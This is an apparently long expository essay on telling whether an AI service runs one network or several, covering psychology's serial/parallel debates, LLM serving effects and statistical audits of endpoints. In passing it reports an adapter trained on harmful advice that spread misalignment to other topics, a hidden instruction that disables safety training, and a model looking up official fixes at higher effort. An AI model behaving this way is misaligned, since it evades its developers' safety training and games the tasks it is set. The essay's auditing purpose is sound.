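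The method can divide a process into stages only if the process has stages. Psychologists found it hard to establish whether the mind does things one at a time, even in what looked like an ideal case. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* describes an experiment that Sternberg published in 1966. People saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later they saw a single digit and had to say whether it had been on the list. Their reaction times rose in proportion to the length of the list and did not depend on the digit's position in it. The obvious interpretation is that people check the digits one by one and continue to the end even after finding a match.

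Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, agrees that the straight line ruled out a significant class of parallel models, in which the mind checks all the digits at once. But he had shown in the 1970s that other parallel models give exactly the same times as a serial one. Here is one such pair for a list of four digits, again with invented numbers.

The serial model checks the digits one at a time in random order. Each check takes a random amount of time, averaging 40 milliseconds, so the whole list takes 160 milliseconds on average. A check is just as likely to end in the next millisecond however long it has been running.

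The parallel model checks all four digits at once, but the checks share a fixed amount of capacity. Each runs at a quarter of full speed and would take 160 milliseconds on average at that speed. With four running, the first finishes after an average of 160/4 = 40 milliseconds. The other three then share the freed capacity. Each now needs another 120 milliseconds on average, so the next finishes after 120/3 = 40. The last two waits are 80/2 = 40 and 40/1 = 40, so this list also takes 160 milliseconds on average.

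The two models predict the same distribution of times across trials for a list of any length, so no number of such trials could separate them. An operator who finds that a service takes longer with each extra document faces the same difficulty, because the service may be reading the documents in turn or together on shared hardware.

Townsend did not think the problem was hopeless, and better experiments can sometimes distinguish serial and parallel models. Suppose there are two items, each taking 100 milliseconds to process, and the experimenter can slow either one by another 100. A serial system takes 200 milliseconds with neither item slowed, 300 with one slowed and 400 with both. A parallel system that must finish both items, and does not share capacity between them, takes 100 milliseconds with neither slowed and 200 with one or both slowed, because the delays overlap. The experimenter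 has to know that slowing one item does not affect the other.

### Anderson, Pylyshyn and the pictures in the head

In the 1970s psychologists argued about whether people who imagine something store a kind of picture or a set of propositions, meaning abstract statements about what is where. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could never settle the matter, because every experiment tests a representation together with the processes that work on it, and either representation will fit the results given suitable processes.

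Anderson's example was a task in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture model, the mind holds the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turns the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional model, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines and angles, and it changes the recorded tilt in small steps. If each step is 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 90 degrees takes nine steps in both models. Both therefore predict that people take longer when the letter is tilted further.

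The general proof treats a model as three operations. E encodes what the person sees, T transforms the result, and D turns it into a response. Let f be a translation from pictures into propositions that loses no distinctions, and let f⁻¹ be the translation back. Then the mimic is

E* = f ∘ E, T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹, D* = D ∘ f⁻¹

where each formula runs from right to left. Each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so the mimic always gives the same response as the original. It also goes through matching steps, which allows it to match the reaction times as well. For that Anderson had to assume that the mimic could do its extra translating fast enough to keep pace, and nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out.

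Anderson still thought that theories could be tested. A wrong prediction rules out a model, along with every other model that makes the same predictions. Considerations other than behaviour, such as efficiency, might also help. In one set of experiments, complicated shapes took no longer to match than simple ones, but complicated verbal material took longer than simple verbal material. A theory with a single code for both could reproduce this only by supposing that the mind does not use its faster method on verbal material, which Anderson thought outrageously inefficient. He therefore allowed that efficiency might show that there are two codes, but not what either one is.

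Buller distrusts arguments from efficiency and cites the digit experiment as a reason. If people keep searching a list after finding what they want, the brain doesn't always use the quickest method. Arguments from efficiency are probably safer for a commercial AI service, because its owner pays for every wasted step.

Zenon Pylyshyn, who sided with the propositions, had little quarrel with the mimicry itself. Pylyshyn (1979) saw "no difficulty" in inventing a propositional model that would reproduce the reaction times for rotated images. The dispute was about what follows from this, and it turned on two kinds of equivalence. Two programs are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also get there by corresponding steps. In an example that Buller discusses, a computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126.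 It might be calculating

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

or it might replace the final n with 2n − n. The outputs are the same for every n, but one program does more work.

Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, argued that psychologists already choose between weakly equivalent theories and are right to do so. If one theory needs an added equation to predict reaction times, and in another the times follow from the number of operations, psychologists prefer the second. Errors can also help them choose. Adding 47 and 38 in columns and counting up from 47 both give 85 when done correctly, but someone who forgets to carry will get 75, while someone who miscounts is more likely to get 84 or 86.

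Pylyshyn also asked whether a pattern changes with what people believe. Red and yellow light look orange together whatever the viewer believes about colour. But someone planning to attend a conference will drop the plan after a phone call saying it is cancelled, even if the call is mistaken. He attributed the colour result to a fixed mechanism and the change of plan to beliefs and reasoning.

*Distinguishing theories of representation* also criticises Anderson's proof, listing five fallacies in his argument and holding that the theorem does not support his conclusions. Pylyshyn's alternative was to use timing, but Buller argues that timing can decide between programs only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state, so psychologists need to learn about the brain as well. Similarly, an operator who wants to use delays to count steps needs to know something about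 the seller's hardware.

On balance, Pylyshyn's position is more useful to an operator. Anderson proved that a mimic exists, and operators already have to accept that. But a mimic becomes less believable each time it needs a special assumption to fit a new result, and measuring timing and errors is a good way to expose such assumptions.

### State-trace analysis

Researchers usually test for a dissociation by checking whether some change affects one task more than another. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) re-examined such claims with a stricter test in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, and some of the dissociations vanished. Unequal effects are weak evidence of separate mechanisms because tasks differ in sensitivity. If tiredness takes 5 points off an easy test and 20 off a hard one, tiredness alone can explain both drops.

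Donald Bamber introduced the stricter test, state-trace analysis, in 1979. The researcher plots the score on one task against the score on the other, one point per condition, and ignores how far apart the points are. If a single underlying variable drives both scores, and each score always rises or always falls as that variable increases, the points must lie on one curve that also always rises or always falls. *State-trace analysis*, a paper on what the method finds in a connectionist network, explains that researchers take one curve as evidence for a single process and more than one as evidence for several.

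The reading example fails this test. The patients' scores, (85, 40) and (45, 80), lie on a falling curve, so one variable that helped with concrete words and hurt with abstract ones could have produced both. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce single and double dissociations. They proposed looking for a reversed association, in which two scores move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others.

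Suppose the supplier can set the reasoning effort on its help desk, and finds these percentages of correct answers (also invented):

| Condition | Invoices | Toxicology |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 70 | 40 |
| Medium effort | 80 | 55 |
| High effort | 90 | 75 |
| Medium effort, toxicology handbook attached | 75 | 65 |

More effort raises both scores, and the first three points lie on one rising curve. Attaching the handbook at medium effort raises the toxicology score and lowers the invoice score. This is a reversed association, so no single variable of the permitted kind can produce all four points.

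It still doesn't follow that there are two networks. The handbook gives the model facts about toxicology but clutters its prompt when the question is about an invoice. The four conditions therefore vary both effort and the contents of the prompt, and one network responds to both. State-trace analysis counts the variables that change in an experiment, not the systems. It can also miss a second system, because two networks that share one effort setting might trace a single curve.

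The test also assumes that each score only rises or only falls as the underlying variable increases. If extra effort helps up to a point and then leads the model to overthink, a single variable can make the curve double back. Random error can also push points off a curve, so the supplier would need many answers per condition before relying on the 5-point drop on invoices.

### A microprocessor with a known design

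Psychologists rarely find out whether their inferences were correct, because nobody has the brain's design. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 main transistors (tiny switches) in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

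To imitate brain damage, they forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, another 200 were each needed by two games, and 186 were each needed by only one. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, although a neuroscientist with this result might conclude that one is. The transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add numbers, and a game fails if it needs a circuit that is broken.

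Other methods went wrong in similar ways. The switching of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors they displayed had no direct connection with that brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip found some real connections and missed others. An analysis of all the transistors together picked out the chip's clock signal but didn't explain how the chip processes information.

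Jonas and Kording had complete access to the inside of the processor, which operators don't have with a model. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* discusses the study and asks whether examining the processor is even the best way to learn what processes govern its behaviour. Jonas and Kording suggested that it would have helped to control exactly which instructions the chip was running, so as to isolate one operation, and to have a better theory of what to look for, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one.

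### From patients to endpoints

An operator has much of the control that Jonas and Kording wanted over their chip's instructions. Psychologists have less control because human subjects remember earlier questions, get tired and improve with practice, and no two patients have quite the same injury. A new API conversation carries nothing over from earlier ones unless the service adds memory, so the operator can ask the same question a thousand times, or ask two versions that differ by one word.

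If the supplier tests 100 topics and five look unusually weak, it can set those scores aside and retest the five topics with new questions. Weakness that came from chance will mostly disappear. The supplier should also mix topics together instead of testing one on Monday and another on Tuesday, because the seller may change the service overnight.

Repeating the tests doesn't solve Plaut's problem, because a damaged copy of his network is missing the same connections in every test. The additive-factors method doesn't get much easier either. It needs changes that affect only one stage, and an operator rarely knows whether a longer prompt or a higher effort setting does that.

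Operators also cannot damage the service. Their closest equivalent to a lesion is an outage, which might stop toxicology answers while invoice answers continue, but they can't choose when it happens or what breaks. Even then, the fault may lie in a filter or a database that only toxicology questions use. As with the Donkey Kong transistor, the selective failure would not show that the model has a separate mechanism for toxicology.

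The supplier can, however, test its methods on a system whose design it knows, as the microprocessor study did. It could use two openly available models to build one help desk with a router and another with a single model and an extra instruction for toxicology. If its test finds two networks in both, the supplier should not use that test to accuse the seller.

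## How one network can act like several, and several like one

Giving one model an extra instruction in a mock help desk is a small version of an experiment researchers have run many times. They keep a network's weights fixed, change one thing around it, and measure how much its behaviour changes. Some changes that a seller could make in an afternoon have altered results as much as replacing the model might.

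### Instructions, sampling and adapters

The easiest thing for a seller to change is the system prompt, the hidden text it puts before the operator's message. One added line can shift the probability of every token in the answer. If the seller adds a persona, such as by telling the model to answer toxicology questions as a cautious safety officer, the same weights will probably produce flatter answers.

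The effect on accuracy depends on the task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models directly and then inside software that called them several times with added instructions. One DeepSeek model's rate of biased answers to ambiguous questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. The largest fall on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 37.8 points. Splitting a question into several calls may have caused part of these changes, so the figures probably overstate the effect of wording alone. In a coding study that Rombaut cites, prompts that added or removed testing changed the results by at most 2.6 points.

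Sampling settings mostly change how often an operator sees a model's less likely answers, so two endpoints with the same weights can seem to have different quirks. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives its usual one-token answer with probability 0.98 and an unusual one with probability 0.02. Halving the temperature squares the 49-to-1 odds against the unusual answer, so it appears about once in 2,400 tries instead of once in 50. Another common setting, top-p, can remove it altogether. At 0.95, top-p keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability, which here means the usual answer alone.

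An adapter changes the calculation itself. The most common kind leaves a layer's grid of weights, W, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner grids, B and A. For an input x, the layer then computes

(W + BA)x

instead of Wx. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. The smallest possible adapter for it, one column times one row, holds 10,000. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed that a single adapter of this smallest kind, trained on narrowly harmful advice, could make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. A seller who attached an adapter only to toxicology requests could change the answers a great deal while storing almost nothing extra.

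### Reasoning effort

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied the effort setting of eight models and kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same. On software repairs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed at every setting, its average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4 as effort increased, and the cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The model also became more likely to look up the official repair, which the software's history sometimes contained. It did so on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Someone who read only the transcripts could reasonably have guessed that two different models had written them.

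Less reasoning doesn't always make a service faster or cheaper. On tasks it could solve at any setting, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls with reasoning switched off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. The extra steps made up for the missing reasoning.

Higher effort also helps on some subjects and hurts on others. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, compared low and high effort on 200 questions. One of OpenAI's Sol models improved from 59.5% to 74.0%, while a Gemini model fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The Sol model's accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on stress patterns in transparent materials. There were only ten questions of each type, so the fall of two questions could be chance, though the rise of six is less likely to be. If the supplier saw one subject improve and another get worse overnight, a changed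 effort setting could plausibly explain it.

Such mixed results are common. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), more effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks). In *Bench the Weights* (2026), which asks agents to debug neural networks, Gemini 4 Neon's score fell from 37% at medium effort to 25% at extra-high, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rose from 17% to 25%.

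Output length is a steadier sign of a model's effort setting than accuracy is. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one set of weights running in three coding harnesses. In all three, each increase in effort lengthened the average output, while accuracy levelled off or dipped at some intermediate settings. An operator who suspects that the effort setting has changed should check token counts before test scores.

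### Why the same prompt can give different answers at temperature zero

A single network often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score and the answers should be identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of the variation to how busy the server is.

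Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server can turn this into a different answer in five steps:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. The busier it is, the larger the batch.
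2. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up each sum on the graphics card. With many requests, one part of the card can do a whole sum. With few, several parts may each add up a portion and then combine their totals.
3. The numbers go into the sum in a different order, so the rounding comes out slightly differently.
4. The small differences pass through the layers to the scores for the next token. They rarely matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied they can change which one comes first.
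5. The software adds the winning token to the text. Every later token depends on it, so the two answers can drift far apart.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 runs. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The lab then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

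The calculation is repeatable if the whole batch of requests is the same, but an operator can't control who else is sending requests. A popular explanation for varying results is that the parts of a graphics card work at the same time and may finish in a different order on each run. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in roughly these terms. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, and its evidence is convincing. It repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics card and got exactly the same result each time.

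The experiment also bears on some observers' earlier inference that GPT-4's variable answers were a sign of a mixture of experts. The Qwen model in the test is a mixture of experts, and its answers became perfectly repeatable once the order of the sums was fixed. Yuan and colleagues found the same kind of variation in four models that have no experts.

Fixing the order makes responses slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of its two repeatable versions. The popular serving programs SGLang and vLLM have since adopted the method, but *LLM-42* (2026) finds that it slows every request, including those from customers who don't need repeatability. Most sellers therefore have a reason to leave the variation in.

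### Numerical precision and caching

The size of these rounding errors depends on how many bits the computer uses for each number. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. With a common 16-bit format, one 7-billion-weight reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the twelve combinations. With a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. The competition has only 30 questions, which exaggerates the swings. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation with the 16-bit format was about 1 point.

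Two candidate words can have almost equal probabilities. In one recorded run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, the figures were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have" and the answer continued differently.

Sellers can also save memory by rounding the weights to as few as four bits (quantization). *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined how this interacts with caching, where a server stores its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when that text recurs. The experiment sent requests one at a time at temperature zero, so batch size could not vary. Without caching, repeated runs matched in every token and log-probability. With caching, a small Qwen model took a different course in 37.4% of 80 multi-step tasks at 16 bits and in 82.5% at four bits. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, some answers changed from right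 to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

The supplier could send a question twice and get two different answers because the second request used the cache. The answers could even follow a daily pattern, since traffic follows working hours. Neither result would be good evidence of a second network.

### The same weights in different harnesses

Four studies can be used to compare the effects of changing the harness with those of changing the model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in two harnesses. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested nine models on organising scattered information. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and counted how many tasks switched between pass and fail. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding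 Agents Have Converged*, analysed other teams' submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a public leaderboard for software repair.

| Study | Effect of changing the harness | Effect of changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | range of 8.7 points | range of 45.1 points |
| *InfoOrgBench* | range of 1.3 points | range of 27.2 points |
| Liu and Han | 13% of outcomes switch | 26% of outcomes switch |
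| Liu and colleagues | median range of 15.6 points | median range of 12.0 points |

The first three are controlled experiments, and in each the model matters more. The leaderboard figures are weaker evidence, because teams with different skills and budgets entered at different times, and all of those differences are counted as effects of the harness. Still, the gap between models depends on which models are tested. Shi and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and two neighbouring models from one company would usually differ much less.

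Liu and Han reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most earlier studies lack. That also switched 13% of the outcomes, so by this measure a typical change of harness was no more noticeable than a rerun. The model also tended to edit the same files across harnesses. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, two runs in one harness scored 0.80, runs in different harnesses 0.79, and runs with different models 0.74.

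Averages hide some very large effects in particular pairings of model and harness, though. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents 39 tasks that involved reproducing the results of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 94.9% of them in OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, and 51.3% in another harness, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so that harness does not hold back every model. The choice of harness changed how GPT-5.4 worked. In Codex CLI it almost always took its answers from the code's output, whereas in CORE-Agent it read them from an image of a chart in 56% of runs, often after giving up on the original code.

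Sometimes a minor technical detail affects how well a model performs. One of the models in Liu and Han's study did 8 to 9 points worse in a harness called OpenCode, probably because OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. An operator who saw those failures might well have suspected a weaker model.

A new harness can also produce gains on one kind of task and losses on another, the pattern that makes people suspect a router. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 coding tasks in Anthropic's harness and in a neutral one. The averages were almost the same, 48.8% and 50.0%. But Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on repairs to existing software and 23.7 points ahead on programming contests. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest tasks, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

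Even habits that look like personality can come from the harness. When *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions, how often they asked for clarification varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. Nearly all of the variation between harnesses came from one harness, NullClaw, so the result may not hold for harnesses in general.

A harness can also make one network play several parts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a design in which the same model plans the work, carries it out, and then judges the result. It compared this design with a simple loop and with a design that plans once and then acts, using GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between designs when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures.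 The simple loop also had slightly different tools. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. Transcripts from the three-part design would look like a conversation among colleagues, even though one model produced all the text.

A good harness can help a weak model, but only up to a point. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that earlier Claude models had struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with harnesses that gave them extra tools. Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. This is a company's account of its own product, and Anthropic didn't say how many attempts Fable 5 needed. Still, the result suggests that completing a hard task is better evidence of a strong model when an operator can rule out help from a harness, because a weaker model with a lot of help might also succeed.

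### When different networks behave alike

The opposite mistake is to see one network where there are several. Distillation makes this easy, because it trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the teacher gives token i a probability of p(i) and the student gives it q(i), training tries to reduce

L = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and L is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. For example, if the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a student that matches them has a loss of 0.61. A student that gives them 0.5 each has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.76. A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on the teacher's answers instead. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to do this with Claude, and Fable 5 passes requests to Opus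 4.8 when they look like such attempts.

Models can also become similar without direct copying, because developers train them on much of the same public text and aim for the same tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found that the two leading systems each solved 396 of the 500 problems. The top ten all solved the same 285 and all failed the same 51. In a typical pair of leading systems, the stronger one solved 93.5% of the problems that the weaker one solved, compared with about 77% expected by chance for systems with those scores. This doesn't show how much their training data overlap, because some problems are easy for any good system and some entries may use the same model. But it does make a test of ability a poor way to tell the best systems apart. Shi and colleagues came to a similar conclusion from their 54 benchmarks, where one general factor explained most of the variation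 in scores.

Several calls working together can be just as hard to notice. Nadgir and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 39 tasks, alone and with up to one, three, six or nine subagents, which are extra copies of the model that work on part of a task. It scored 94.9% alone, and 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4% as the limit on subagents rose. Each of those scores is within one task of the score it got alone.

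Developers can also train one network on the work of a group of models. In 2024 Justin Chih-Yao Chen, Swarnadeep Saha and colleagues did this with their method, MAGDi. They recorded discussions in which several large models answered a question, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers. They then trained a smaller model on these records, including the connections between the answers, and taught it to distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect. On seven tests of mathematics and common sense, the smaller model did better than models trained on the answers of a single teacher, and it was about ten times as efficient as the group. An operator might find traces of several teachers in its answers even though only one network is running.

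This kind of training can tie a network to the software around it. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. A sudden drop in quality could therefore come from moving the same network to a new harness, even a good one.

### Observations that could separate the causes

Either one network or two could produce most of the symptoms above. For each symptom, the table lists the follow-up test most likely to help, though none of these tests is conclusive.

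| Observed difference | Causes within one network | Causes that need a second network | Observation that would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt gives different answers at temperature zero | Batch size, caching, low numerical precision | A router that splits traffic between networks | Log-probabilities of the first token over many repeats. Rounding usually moves them slightly, while two different networks should produce two separate groups. |
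| Answers on one topic are flatter or less accurate | Uneven training, an added instruction, an adapter, lower effort | A router or fallback for that topic | The earlier token-count test, which attaches the same passage to questions on different topics, run with a short passage and a long one. |
| Answers on one topic take longer | More reasoning, a longer prompt, extra steps in the harness | A refused attempt before a fallback, or a second model that checks the answer | Delay compared with reasoning tokens at a fixed effort setting. A delay that remains when the token counts match needs another explanation. |
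| Some tasks improve and others get worse on the same day | A new effort setting, system prompt or harness | A replacement network | The same questions sent to the model directly through the API. If the results there haven't changed, suspect the harness or the app's instructions. |
| An answer seems to contain a draft, criticism and a revision | High effort, one model playing several roles, training on group discussions | Cooperating models | Usage records that list each call and name its model. The text alone can't settle this. |
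| Two endpoints make nearly the same mistakes | One network under two names | Distillation or shared training data | Rare errors and the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which a student is less likely to copy exactly than common answers. |

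## Statistical tests on repeated answers

One model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so an operator who wants to check an endpoint against the genuine model has to compare how often each answer comes up. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. The operator tests whether the endpoint's answers and a reference sample could plausibly have come from the same source. The reference sample may come from an open model on the operator's own computer, from the developer's API, or from the same endpoint at an earlier date.

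A test of this kind can raise a false alarm by flagging an endpoint that matches the reference, or it can miss a real difference. Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and then measure the test's power, which is the chance that it detects a real difference. Power rises with the number of answers and the size of the difference. Neither the false-alarm rate nor the power means much alone, since a test that never flags anything has no false alarms but misses every real difference.

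### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

A tester can count how often each one-word answer appears, but longer answers hardly ever repeat. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible answers of 50 tokens, and two samples of answers from the same model may have none in common.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, got round this by scoring how similar any two answers are and then comparing averages. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

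MMD = S(reference, reference) + S(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × S(reference, endpoint)

Here S is the average similarity between two answers, one from each source in brackets. If the endpoint matches the reference, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Suppose model A answers a question with "7" 90% of the time and "3" otherwise, while model B answers "7" 10% of the time and "3" otherwise. A pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. Two answers from A match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and so do two from B. An answer from A matches one from B with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The MMD is therefore 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.18 = 1.28.

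For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token or character, so texts that only partly match still contribute. But each position counts separately, so two endpoints get an MMD of zero if each character is as common at each position in one endpoint's answers as in the other's, even if the endpoints combine the characters differently.

Two samples from the same model will still differ a little. To measure how much, a tester can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the MMD. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of MMD values that chance alone produces. If the real MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test flags the endpoint.

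Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers to each, so each side had 250 answers of up to 50 tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five open models. (A watermark is a deliberate bias in word choice that lets a seller recognise its model's text later.)

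That comparison used tokens, but many APIs return plain text, and comparing texts character by character is harder. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, the test detected an eight-bit version only 7% of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate. It detected a four-bit version and models from other families 100% of the time, and two related models about 75% of the time. After a Llama model was trained on computer code for only 42 steps, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

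### An audit of 31 commercial endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies. Each endpoint gave paid access to one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Sellers commonly run models with 16-bit numbers, so the test flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. The most expensive single audit cost $0.93. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

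Some of the gaps were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a large distance doesn't necessarily mean a different model. In the samples Gao and colleagues print, Perplexity's answers are all close to a single sentence, while the answers from Meta's weights vary more. A temperature lower than the one they requested would cause this, and several other settings might too. The audit is good evidence that eleven endpoints differed from the published weights, but it doesn't show why.

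### One answer to each question

Sending the same prompt ten times uses up the budget, and a seller can easily notice it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead send 100 everyday prompts to the endpoint once each, and run the genuine model 100 times on every prompt on their own machine.

They then score how unusual each answer is. For every token in the answer, they find its position in the genuine model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely and starting at 1, and they average the logarithms of these positions. Finally, they rank the endpoint's answer among the 100 local ones. An answer that scores above 73 of them gets a rank of 0.73.

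If the endpoint runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere, so the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs something else, they tend to bunch. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the bunching:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i))²

Here n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest rank. With four prompts, evenly spread ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of about 0.02, and ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61.

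Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the MMD test, giving each 100 requests and averaging its power over shares of substituted traffic from none to all. Against a four-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. Neither could reliably detect the eight-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. The rank test did much better, at 0.86 to 0.90, when the substitute was the original network with a hidden instruction designed to switch off its safety training. Detecting a difference is therefore poor evidence of a second network, since a hidden instruction can also cause a difference.

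Trivial faults can also cause a test to flag a model. The MMD test flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every trial, but the cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%. The rank test had flagged the same endpoint in 19% of trials. The rank test's main limitation is that it requires the genuine weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT.

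### Honest sellers with different settings

Most sellers choose their own default temperature, repetition penalties and system prompt, and seldom publish them. To avoid falsely accusing an honest seller, a tester has to compare the endpoint with a range of legitimate configurations. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, shows how much this can reduce a test's statistical power. It recalibrated versions of the MMD test and the rank test to accept 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of each model. Neither test ever detected the substitution in simulations with 200 requests where a cheaper model answered 10% of the time.

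The paper's own method looks for a few odd answers within a batch, which suggest that another model answered some of the requests, because a legitimate change of settings would shift all the answers together. It first finds the temperature at which the whole batch looks most typical of the genuine model. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected, and flags the endpoint if there are more of these than legitimate configurations produce. In 13 of 16 test settings, it detected a substitute supplying 10% of the answers at least 69% of the time. With ordinary user settings, it detected the previous Qwen release 69% of the time when one host served that model, but never when the developer's own platform did.

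The knowledge test from Fang and colleagues handles honest differences in another way. A new system prompt is unlikely to change the boiling point a model gives for an obscure chemical. They first measure how often the genuine model's answers differ from its own stored answers (4.3% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6), then flag an endpoint whose answers differ significantly more often. In a test with 16 models, this detected all 155 substitutions by a model of the same price class or cheaper, with no false alarms in 16 checks.

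Fang and colleagues also tested five genuine models with different role instructions, temperatures and attached documents. Their test raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while the MMD test raised 29. But their test also accepted all nine quantized versions, some of them at four bits. This may satisfy an operator who wants to know whether the advertised model is answering, but it would not satisfy one who is paying for full precision.

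### Tracking one endpoint over time

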